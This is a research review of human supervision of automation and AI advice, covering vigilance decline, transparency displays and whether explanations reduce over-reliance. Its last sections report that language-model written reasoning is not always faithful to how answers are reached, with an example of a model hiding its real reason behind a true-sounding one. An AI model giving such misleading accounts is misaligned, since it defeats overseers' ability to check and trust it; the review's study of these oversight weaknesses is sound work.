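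Accuracy on the tank task fell over time, especially for the group with the less reliable software. The students also accepted fewer of the software's recommendations as the session went on, contrary to a common theory that tired people save effort by accepting more. In an earlier study on the same simulator, Lin and colleagues (2018) overloaded people with work and found that they too used the automation less, and that they neglected more tasks. In studies of simulated driving, however, fatigued drivers were more likely to switch automation on. So neither kind of fatigue reliably leads to over-reliance, at least when the software makes obvious mistakes at the rates these students saw.

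Sleepiness is the easiest of the three to measure. In the psychomotor vigilance task, a timer starts at unpredictable moments and the person stops it as quickly as possible. Researchers usually count how often the response takes half a second or longer. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects of sleep loss, even in three-minute versions of the test. *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously* (Sharpe, Horne and Blacker, 2026) cites studies in which radiologists were slower and less accurate after overnight shifts. A display may help a bored or overloaded supervisor, but it cannot make up for lost sleep.

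### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As machines did more, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness declined and people performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For example, software that marks suspicious invoices should leave its supervisor better prepared for a failure than software that also decides which ones to pay.

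Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) doubted that this trade-off applies to professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* reports that more automation did not bring the expected losses among licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the effect. If extra automation does little to improve routine work, the lack of losses during failures is weaker evidence against a trade-off.

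The pooled experiments are good evidence that heavier automation can leave people unprepared, but weaker evidence that it will do so in a well-run control room. Plant operators have years of training, written procedures and alarms, and they know that their job is to deal with faults, while a student who first used the software an hour ago has none of these advantages. The experiments are probably a better guide to the users of consumer products, who seldom have any training.

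### Whether training or design can stop the decline

Sharpe and colleagues argue that ergonomics has been too optimistic about attention, because attention may have biological limits that training, motivation and better interfaces cannot remove. They cite a recent review of occupational studies in which performance declined within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding tasks. Lifeguards' experience and working memory affected how quickly their performance declined, but did not prevent the decline. Even experienced meditators, who practise controlling their attention, eventually decline on objective tests. Stimulants such as caffeine and modafinil reduce the decline without eliminating it.

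Sharpe and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence does not settle whether there is a hard limit, but they overstate part of it. They take the large effect sizes in the occupational studies (partial eta squared often above 0.70) to mean that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance. Partial eta squared leaves out variation explained by other factors and, in studies that test the same people repeatedly, usually leaves out lasting differences between them too. A value of 0.70 can therefore accompany a fairly small drop in detection if nearly everyone drops by a similar amount.

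Some changes to the task help considerably. In an experiment described by Wohleber and colleagues, people watching for threats to a drone showed the usual decline when they only had to report them. The decline disappeared in a follow-up where people could use a mouse to destroy the threats they detected. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) tested regular feedback during an 18-minute task. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the change without feedback and by 0.40 with it.

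Feedback is difficult to provide outside the laboratory. An experimenter knows when a target appeared and can tell people they missed it, but a car cannot tell its driver about a missed truck that it never detected itself. In a week without failures, there is nothing to report unless someone plants test items. Sharpe and colleagues prefer to fit the job to people's attention, for example by rotating staff or shifting work between person and machine. But the experiments with action and feedback suggest that it is too early to treat the decline as fixed, especially over short periods.

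### From the laboratory to the job

Most of these participants were students with little at stake, and nobody could be hurt. Wohleber's received course credit, and Hart's were paid $125 with a chance to win a $250 gift card. A driver who fails to notice a truck may die, which ought to make drivers more careful, although Mackworth's experience with urging participants to try harder suggests that motivation has limits. Sessions were also short compared with working shifts. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, operators of the Predator, an armed US military drone, could work shifts of up to 12 hours.

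Some researchers doubt that the vigilance decrement carries over to real work at all. Workers often take breaks or switch between tasks, and Hancock (2013) attributes the decline partly to laboratory displays that bore people and give them no sense of control. This objection is weaker for partial driving automation, where the driver's job is much like watching the clock in the clock test.

The largest difference is in how often the machine fails. Even the better software in Wohleber's experiment was wrong about once in every seven or eight recommendations, a rate few people would accept in a car. Experimenters choose such rates because they need enough failures to analyse. At two events a minute, a participant sees 240 in two hours. If 1 event in 10,000 were a failure, the 131 students would have seen about three failures in total.

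Student participants usually know they are in a monitoring experiment and can guess that something will go wrong. Compared with these students, real supervisors should miss a larger share of failures because failures are rarer and shifts are longer, but training and fear of the consequences should reduce that share. Laboratory figures can't establish the net effect, so a detection rate from one of these experiments should not be used in a safety case for a car or an AI agent.

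## Operator experiments with transparent displays

Transparency experiments vary how much information a machine displays about itself, whereas experiments on vigilance and complacency usually vary the task, the machine's reliability or the length of the watch. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 transparency experiments. Just over half were in the military domain, where one person may have to supervise several unmanned vehicles. Eight based their displays on the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, a design guide that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014.

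### The transparency model

SAT starts from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) and sets out what a machine should show its supervisor about its behaviour to support each level. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes how Stowers and colleagues turned the model into screens for a mission planner. The planner offers two ways of sending out unmanned vehicles, for example to search for a man, and recommends one.

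1. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. The planner's screen shows the plan itself, with no reasons.
2. Level 2 adds the machine's reasoning. The screen now shows how much weight the planner gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage. It also notes that one vehicle, the Hawk, is the fastest aircraft, and that another, the Panther, can avoid pedestrians.
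3. Level 3 adds predicted outcomes and uncertainty. The screen shows how well each plan should do and predicts that the Hawk will arrive first. It also admits that the planner does not know how long the search will take and has assumed that it will be short.

The assumption disclosed at Level 3 may be the most useful information on the screen, because a supervisor who knows that the man is hiding in a forest can see that the assumption is bad, even if every other figure looks right.

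Chen and colleagues did not claim that every display needs all three levels. Someone in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, although Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this.

### Displays that helped

Mercado and colleagues used a similar planner in one of the experiments most favourable to transparent displays. Participants read intelligence messages about the mission, then either accepted the planner's recommended plan or chose the alternative. Bhaskara reports the results for three displays. The figures for the plan alone are calculated from the gains she reports.

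| Display | Good recommendations accepted | Bad recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The uncertainty information hardly changed how often participants accepted good plans, but it helped them reject many more bad ones. These averages imply that their sensitivity, the signal detection measure of how well they told good plans from bad, rose from about 0.8 to 1.6 with reasons and to 2.1 with uncertainty information, so they had not simply become more suspicious. They took no longer to decide and reported no more workload.

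The display in the experiment was unusually helpful because its supporting information was always accurate, even when the planner recommended the wrong plan. When a car fails to detect a truck, its model of the road is wrong as well as its plan, so a display based on that model would also be wrong.

Transparent displays can also help professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret what an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings was doing in 16 traffic situations. Four displays gave different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs. More transparent displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic generally reduced their awareness, but transparency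 cancelled this effect on their comprehension of the system's reasoning.

However, the navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and plans when the display showed its reasoning. A navigator with ten minutes before a possible collision has time for this, unlike a driver with three seconds. Van de Merwe and colleagues also advise caution in time-critical uses.

In nuclear control rooms, the benefit of transparency seems to depend on what the automation does. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found the expected benefits for component-level automation, which controls individual parts of a plant. A third experiment failed to replicate them for automation that carried out steps of the operating procedures. They therefore warn against assuming that the principle extends to more agent-like automation.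 This limit is significant because supervisors of such automation have more activity to follow while doing less of the work themselves.

Transparency in a power plant also helps people investigate failures. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, write that licence holders and regulators must be able to trace what the automation did if it fails. A record can make this possible even if nobody was watching the screen at the time.

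### When more information stopped helping

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested a program called RoboLeader, which helped participants guide a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city. In three missions of about 30 minutes each, RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, 6 of them wrong. Messages from a commander gave participants the information they needed to identify the wrong suggestions. Participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer questions about the situation.

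Each of two experiments had 60 participants, split evenly among three displays. One display showed only that RoboLeader recommended a new route. The second added the reason, such as dense fog, and the third also gave the age of the report behind it. In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the original route. In the second, it also showed hazards on the suggested route, and RoboLeader's reasons were correspondingly longer. The last column below is a rough estimate of sensitivity based on the group averages.

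| Display | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: suggestion only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 1.4 |
| Experiment 1: reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 2.2 |
| Experiment 1: reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 1.7 |
| Experiment 2: suggestion only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Experiment 2: reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 1.5 |
| Experiment 2: reason and age of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 1.3 |

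In the first experiment, giving the reason cut wrong acceptances by almost two-thirds, but adding the age of the report undid most of the gain. Wright and colleagues suggest that the extra detail overwhelmed people or left them unsure how to interpret it. For example, fog reported four hours ago may or may not have cleared. Uncertainty seems more likely, because the workload measures gave no sign that people were overwhelmed.

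Those measures included pupil size and the number and length of fixations, which are periods when the eye rests on one point. Wright and colleagues recorded them as signs of mental effort. In the first experiment, the eye measures did not differ significantly between displays among the 36 people with complete data. In the second, people who saw reasons had smaller pupils than those who did not, which suggests less effort. The researchers did not use the eye data to find out how often people checked on RoboLeader.

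The group that caught the most errors in the first experiment also rated RoboLeader as less usable than the other groups did. A company that chose displays by customer satisfaction could therefore reject the one that worked best.

In the second experiment, the reasons made no significant difference. Even people who saw no reasons accepted only 1 wrong suggestion in 6, but they also rejected nearly 4 of the 12 right ones. Their sensitivity was about the same as that of the people without reasons in the first experiment. Information about the other route seems mainly to have made people more willing to reject suggestions, although different people took part in the two experiments. An evaluator who counted only the errors caught would have mistaken this for better judgement.

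Experiments with a robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers gave mixed results too. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students monitor the robot on a screen. One group saw only the robot's status, a second also saw its reasoning, and a third saw predictions and uncertainty as well. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they answered questions about the situation. In a later experiment that Bhaskara reviews, Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing predictions improved people's comprehension and their own forecasts. Those gains were no longer significant when the display also showed uncertainty, whereas in Mercado's experiment uncertainty was the most valuable addition.

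### A bias towards agreeing

Monica Tatasciore, Isabella Gegoff, Shayne Loft and colleagues have run a series of experiments with a program called the Recommender, which advises on which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. A map shows conditions such as rain on each vehicle's route. A fuller display adds graphs of how the program calculated each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. If the program has failed to account for rain, the rain symbol appears on the map but not on the graph, so a participant can catch the error by comparing the two.

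*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which 131 students each completed 200 missions, advised by a Recommender that was right three times in four. With the fuller display, students decided faster, felt less workload, trusted the Recommender more and were better at telling good advice from bad. But their accuracy improved because they accepted more of the good advice. They rejected no more of the bad advice, and their bias towards agreeing with the Recommender grew.

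Accepting more of a program's advice is a gain if people have been ignoring useful advice, but it helps much less when a supervisor's job is to stop failures. Overall accuracy can obscure this difference because most of the advice is good, so accepting more of it raises the score.

The experiment also tested whether confidence information would direct people's attention to the doubtful cases. Half of the students saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice. The fuller display helped no more on those missions than on others, and students who saw confidence information did no better overall.

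Transparency may work better when the display clearly separates reliable advice from unreliable advice. The same paper describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in which pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft. The advice was right 89 per cent of the time when the system's confidence was high and 25 per cent when it was low. Pilots who saw the system's confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability, although many did the opposite of any low-confidence advice.

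Reliability also affects whether people use the display to find errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2024), the group varied the program's reliability and told participants how reliable it was before each block of missions. The paper reports that the fuller display helped people reject bad advice when the program was less reliable, but not when it was more reliable. It suggests that people may not have examined the display closely enough when they expected the advice to be right. This is a small-scale example of the automation conundrum, and it occurred even though participants had no other tasks.

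In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tried removing the recommendation, expecting the added information to help more without it. Participants seemed to examine the information more closely, but it improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. This weakens the case for showing the information without a recommendation, at least when people have only seconds to decide.

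### Why the reviews disagree

Bhaskara reviewed five studies and concluded that showing the machine's reasons generally improved performance, while further information did not reliably improve it more. Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely, screening 1,575 papers and finding 17 experiments. They judged the effects on situation awareness and performance promising, without increasing workload, when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it with some control. This conclusion does not apply to the experiments in which people only monitored the machine. About 70% of the 17 experiments used non-expert participants.

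The 2024 paper on the Recommender also cites Sargent and colleagues (2023) as evidence that transparency can make people's use of automation more accurate without slowing them down or adding to their workload. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, however, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average across comparable studies.

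Part of the disagreement arises because a narrative review can look for a trend in the results, while a meta-analysis estimates an average effect and its uncertainty. In an invented example, ten experiments find an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations. Each has a standard error of 0.25, and the true effects vary between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.5. About seven of the ten would show a benefit, which a reviewer could fairly call a favourable trend. Yet the 95 per cent interval for the average would run from about −0.05 to 0.65, so a meta-analyst could not rule out an average of zero, but would not have shown that the average is zero either.

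The effects probably vary a lot, because researchers have used "high transparency" for very different displays. Mercado's added information about uncertainty, Selkowitz's added predictions, and Wright's added the age of a report. An average effect across these displays is a poor guide to the effect of any one of them.

The reviews also use different measures of success. Van de Merwe and colleagues consider situation awareness, workload and performance, while Rajabiyazdi's result concerns task performance alone. A display can improve a navigator's understanding of a system without improving their steering, or raise a student's score without helping them catch more errors. The reviews give designers reason to test a particular display on a particular task, but not to assume that it will help.

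### Whether people looked without a prompt

Most of these experiments gave people an immediate reason to look at the display.

| Experiment | What prompted people to look | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | A choice between two plans | Choices, decision time, trust and workload |
| Boyce and colleagues | Questions during a monitoring task | Answers, trust and workload |
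| Wright and colleagues | A suggestion to accept or reject | Choices, answers to questions and mental effort |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues (ship navigators) | A request to interpret the system's information | Situation awareness, workload and time to comprehend |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | A mission to decide within 25 seconds | Choices, decision time, trust and workload |

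None of the five studies measured how often people looked at the display unprompted during a long, quiet watch. Skraaning and Jamieson's conclusions are about operators' performance, which does not distinguish noticing a display from understanding it. Of the steps needed to stop a failure, these experiments mostly test noticing, recognising and deciding, in conditions where participants were almost certain to look. Gains like those in Mercado's experiment would be much smaller among supervisors who seldom looked.

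Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) came closest to measuring how often people look at a fuller display without being prompted. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, they made that display optional, hoping that people who chose to see the Recommender's reasoning would pay more attention to it. Across two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants opened the display on 41 per cent of missions. Sixteen per cent never opened it in the first experiment, and 24 per cent in the second. The display took no extra time to load, did not clutter the screen, and could help participants earn a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars.

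Students opened the display more often for missions they had rated as difficult. But they opened it about equally often when a mistake would cost them more of the bonus (40 per cent of missions) and when it would cost them less (37 per cent). Being able to choose whether to open the display did not make their decisions more accurate than a fixed display did.

In *Demand-Driven Transparency For Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2018) found that optional displays can also reduce workload without worsening performance. They compared people who requested information when they wanted it with people who had to step through all of it. In a similar comparison that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, participants asked for the information on 68 per cent of trials. In all these experiments, though, people already had a decision to make, which gave them more reason to request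 information than a supervisor has in the third hour of an uneventful shift.

Some participants fell asleep even during a busy task. Wright and colleagues excluded three people for this reason in the first experiment and two in the second. Boyce and colleagues set up a camera to catch participants dozing off. Excluding sleepers makes sense in a study of how displays affect decisions, but it means the results leave out one of the ways real supervision fails.

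A direct test would have people watch an uneventful system for hours, make it fail once without warning, and record where they were looking. If half of the people with an ordinary display and 70 per cent of those with a transparent one would catch the failure, researchers would need about 90 people per display for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With four-hour sessions, a single comparison would take 720 hours of watching, which helps explain why such experiments are rare. At the $15 an hour that Wright and colleagues paid, however, the participants would cost about $11,000, a small sum for a company that asks its customers to supervise its system in the same way.

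## Experiments with explanations of AI advice

An official who reviews benefit claims with an AI system's help has to make a decision on each claim, so they don't have to keep watch for a rare failure. Most experiments on explanations are modelled on this kind of work. Participants judge a series of cases, such as whether a product review is positive or whether a student will drop out of university, and an AI system recommends an answer to each. Some participants also see an explanation, which may highlight the words that influenced the system most or give reasons in a sentence or two. The researchers know the right answers and make sure some of the advice is wrong. They usually measure over-reliance by counting how often participants accept the wrong advice.

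Experiments with explanations of AI advice need to count agreement with correct advice separately from agreement with wrong advice, because the overall agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose a person decides 100 yes-or-no cases and an AI system gives correct advice on 80 of them.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Agreement with the system | Correct decisions |
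|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 60 | 8 | 68 | 72 |
| With an explanation | 72 | 14 | 86 | 78 |
| Accepting all advice | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

With the explanation, the person makes six more correct decisions, but only because they agree more often with a system that is usually right. They also accept 14 pieces of wrong advice instead of 8, so over-reliance rises from 40 to 70 per cent. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′ in signal detection theory, falls slightly from about 0.9 to 0.8. They would make even more correct decisions if they accepted all the advice.

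The net effect therefore depends on how often the system is right. In this example, the explanation raises acceptance of right advice by 15 percentage points and of wrong advice by 30, so it improves accuracy only if the system is right more than two-thirds of the time. If the system were right half the time, the explanation would reduce the same person's correct decisions from about 68 to 60.

### Explanations that persuade

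By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations helped people make more accurate decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in the studies they reviewed, the AI system would have been more accurate without the person. Explanations could therefore have raised accuracy just by making people more likely to follow the AI's advice.

To rule this out, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the system did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer reviews, judge book reviews or answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The system was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. Everyone who had its help saw its recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

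On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. They were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the system's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. Explaining the system's answer tended to make people more accurate when the answer was right, but it made them less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the answer was wrong.

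The book reviews were an exception, with explanations improving accuracy by 5 per cent even when the system was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people found most of the system's mistakes on these reviews easy to spot, and so learned to rely on it less. Participants also found out after each case whether they had been right, which few supervisors do.

The researchers also tested explanations written by a person, in case poor explanations were to blame. More participants rated these as useful, but participants did not make better decisions with them. Few people seem to have used explanations to check the system's reasoning. In the comments the researchers analysed, 17 people (5 per cent) described doing so, while 29 described using explanations to skim the text faster.

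*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites evidence that simply adding an explanation to a recommendation can raise people's trust in the recommendation, whatever the quality of the explanation.

Better explanations of how a system works can also have drawbacks. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a statistical model. Some participants saw the model's formula, which in its simplest version was based on $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the formula. People who saw the simple formula understood the model better, since they were better at guessing what it would predict. Yet they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people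 who saw a more complex model without its formula.

Showing people the formula made them worse at correcting a large mistake by the model. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this inflated price less than people who could not. The result held when the researchers divided the prices by ten to match the rest of the country, and again in their fourth experiment.

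The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated every price before they heard about the model, a simple kind of cognitive forcing. It also disappeared in the fourth, when a message pointed out the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to take in that they overlooked the odd apartment. They propose a second model that detects unusual cases and warns the user. Such a warning could help a supervisor more than the formula does, provided the second model doesn't fail on the same cases as the first.

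### Explanations that make checking easier

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from experiments in which people solved mazes with AI advice. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) reasoned that people weigh the effort of checking the advice against the benefit of checking, as the supervisor does in the invoice calculation. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will do neither. An explanation should therefore help most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

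Their participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system named an exit and was right four times in five. For some participants, it also highlighted its path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50, which are tedious to solve.

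A second study gave people the same path in words, as a long list of steps such as "left, up, right". This worked no better than giving no explanation, even in the largest mazes. A third study made errors very obvious by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody who saw this accepted a wrong answer. However, only 15 people saw it. Even if 18 per cent of people would accept such an error, a group of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty.

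When 114 people did the large mazes for a bonus, they also accepted fewer wrong answers at 50 cents per correct maze than at 1 cent. This is evidence against the idea that people can't help trusting an explanation.

Mazes are an unusually favourable test of explanations, because the highlighted path always exposed the error and anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. The closest equivalent in a car would be the planned route drawn on the windscreen, running through an undetected truck. A driver could see the problem without knowing anything about the software, whereas a list of the factors behind the car's decision would give them little to compare with the road.

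Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations help a person and a system do better together than either could alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer. They compare a useful explanation to the solution of a puzzle in which each point must be given one of three colours and no two connected points may share a colour. Finding a solution can take a very long time, but checking one only means looking at each connection once. Similarly, a passage from a trusted encyclopedia lets a reader confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted words in a film review don't settle whether the critic liked the film, because the verdict may be in a sentence the system didn't highlight.

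To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that explanations allowed people to verify the AI's advice in five tasks, and in all five, people and AI together outperformed both people alone and AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the recommendation and its confidence. The split is striking, but five tasks are not many, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public.

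On this view, explanations will never help much with some decisions. Nobody can verify today whether a defendant will commit another crime next year, however clearly a system sets out its reasons. Even when a person can check an explanation, finding an error in it may not show that the advice is wrong. If the path a system gives through a maze crosses a wall, another path may still lead to the same exit, so the person has to solve the maze to find out.

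Fok and Weld also object to the usual way of counting over-reliance. Suppose a person is right 60 per cent of the time and the system 99.999 per cent. Accepting the system's advice is clearly sensible, but an experimenter would record over-reliance whenever that advice turned out to be wrong. Fok and Weld would prefer to measure whether people accept advice when the system is likely to do better than they would. That is a fairer test of the person, but an employer who pays someone to catch the system's rare errors still needs to know how many they miss.

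### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Explaining the AI's advice or showing its confidence made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers shift their attention from explanations to how well people and AI each do the task and how to divide it between them.

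The relative skill of the person and the system mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI system was 73 per cent accurate both at detecting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds. People alone were 55 per cent accurate on the reviews and 81 per cent on the birds. Together, people and AI reached 69 per cent on the reviews, worse than the AI alone, and 90 per cent on the birds, better than either alone. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule a machine. If so, a supervisor becomes less useful as the system becomes more skilled than they are, and an explanation does little to give them the skill they would need.

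The meta-analysis measured performance, not over-reliance, so its null result doesn't show that explanations are harmless for someone whose job is to stop failures.

A newer analysis by the same researchers, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), seems to conflict with the earlier one. AI agents searched for papers on generative AI, then extracted and pooled 1,955 results from 420 of them. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Generative systems may give better explanations than older systems did. But the association could also be due to chance, because the researchers ran many such comparisons without correcting for their number, or to other differences between the experiments with explanations and the rest.

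The choice of comparison also matters because, if the system is usually right, an explanation that merely persuades people to follow its advice would still help them do better than people working alone, as the invented figures show. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. Individual experiments also continue to find little effect. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), neither text nor visual explanations significantly improved how well people's reliance matched the correctness of the advice.

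### Whether people read the explanation

Participants in these experiments have to look at the case but don't have to read the explanation. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had assumed that people would read it, but dropped that assumption after seeing their data for *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They chose an answer, saw the AI system's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The researchers analysed data from 283 people, about three-quarters of whom also saw an explanation.

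In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. When the system agreed with their first choice, they took about half as long to make their final choice as when it disagreed. This saves time, but if the person and the system make the same mistake, the person has little reason to study the explanation that might reveal it.

People read for longer when they disagreed with the system. They switched to its answer 48 per cent of the time when it was right and 34 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Explanations in full sentences held people's attention longest and changed the most minds. But people with no experience of AI who were given these explanations switched almost as often when the system was wrong (73 per cent) as when it was right (77 per cent).

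Spillner and colleagues also tested attention by hiding an instruction in one explanation, and 87 per cent of participants missed it. They later decided that they had hidden it too well. The instruction also appeared in the easiest case, where everyone already agreed with the system, so the reading times are better evidence of how people treat explanations.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked people's eye movements as they reviewed nurses' shift plans with AI advice. When the advice came with explanations, their gaze shifted towards the advice and away from the shift plan, although the total time they spent on each did not change reliably. The paper interprets this shift as a sign that people had less need to check the plan by eye. That would be an advantage if the advice were right, but the evidence that it was wrong would be in the plan.

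### Language models that explain their answers

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may mistake this fluency for reliability. Answers can also be partly right, which makes over-reliance harder to measure than with yes-or-no advice.

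Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and some products show users this reasoning, in full or in summary. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how seeing it affects people who can't check an answer themselves. They gave high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people. The last column is an estimate of sensitivity from the group averages.

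| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.2 |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people without informing them, but in their experiment, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. The results for one-sided arguments fit the conclusion better, since these arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Showing arguments for and against the answer was best at preventing over-reliance. However, each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so chance could easily explain the seven-point gap between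 people who saw both sides and people who saw only the answer.

Confusing reasoning seems to have served as a warning. When people found the written reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. If a company edited its model's reasoning to read more smoothly, it could remove one of the few clues non-experts have that an answer might be wrong.

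Flawed reasoning can still persuade people. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how people respond to chains of reasoning that contain errors, and found that those who agreed with the model and trusted it more also detected fewer errors. This is a correlation, so trust may have made people less careful, or people may have kept trusting the model because they missed its errors.

Sources look more promising. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025) in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies in the model's writing reduced reliance on incorrect ones. This fits the verification argument, because a reader can open a source and check whether it supports the answer. But sources help only readers who open them, and Spillner and colleagues suspect from their own experience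 that people often notice a source without reading it.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents how the system reached its answer. An unfaithful explanation can still cite true facts about the case. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a benefit claim because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation cites a missing document. If the document really is missing, an official who checks the explanation will find nothing wrong with it.

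Palod and colleagues cite several studies, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Chen and colleagues (2025), as evidence that the written reasoning of language models is not always faithful to how they reach their answers. Readers have little chance of noticing when it is not. In Palod's experiment, a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered. People still rated these arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with 56.5 per cent for the reasoning R1 had produced.

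Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets a person verify the answer. A model may find the right exit from a maze by a method nobody understands, but a valid path drawn afterwards still proves the answer correct. However, an unfaithful explanation can mislead a supervisor about how the system will behave next time. For example, a driver who is told that the car braked for a shadow, when it had misread a road sign, will expect the next false braking near shadows rather than signs.

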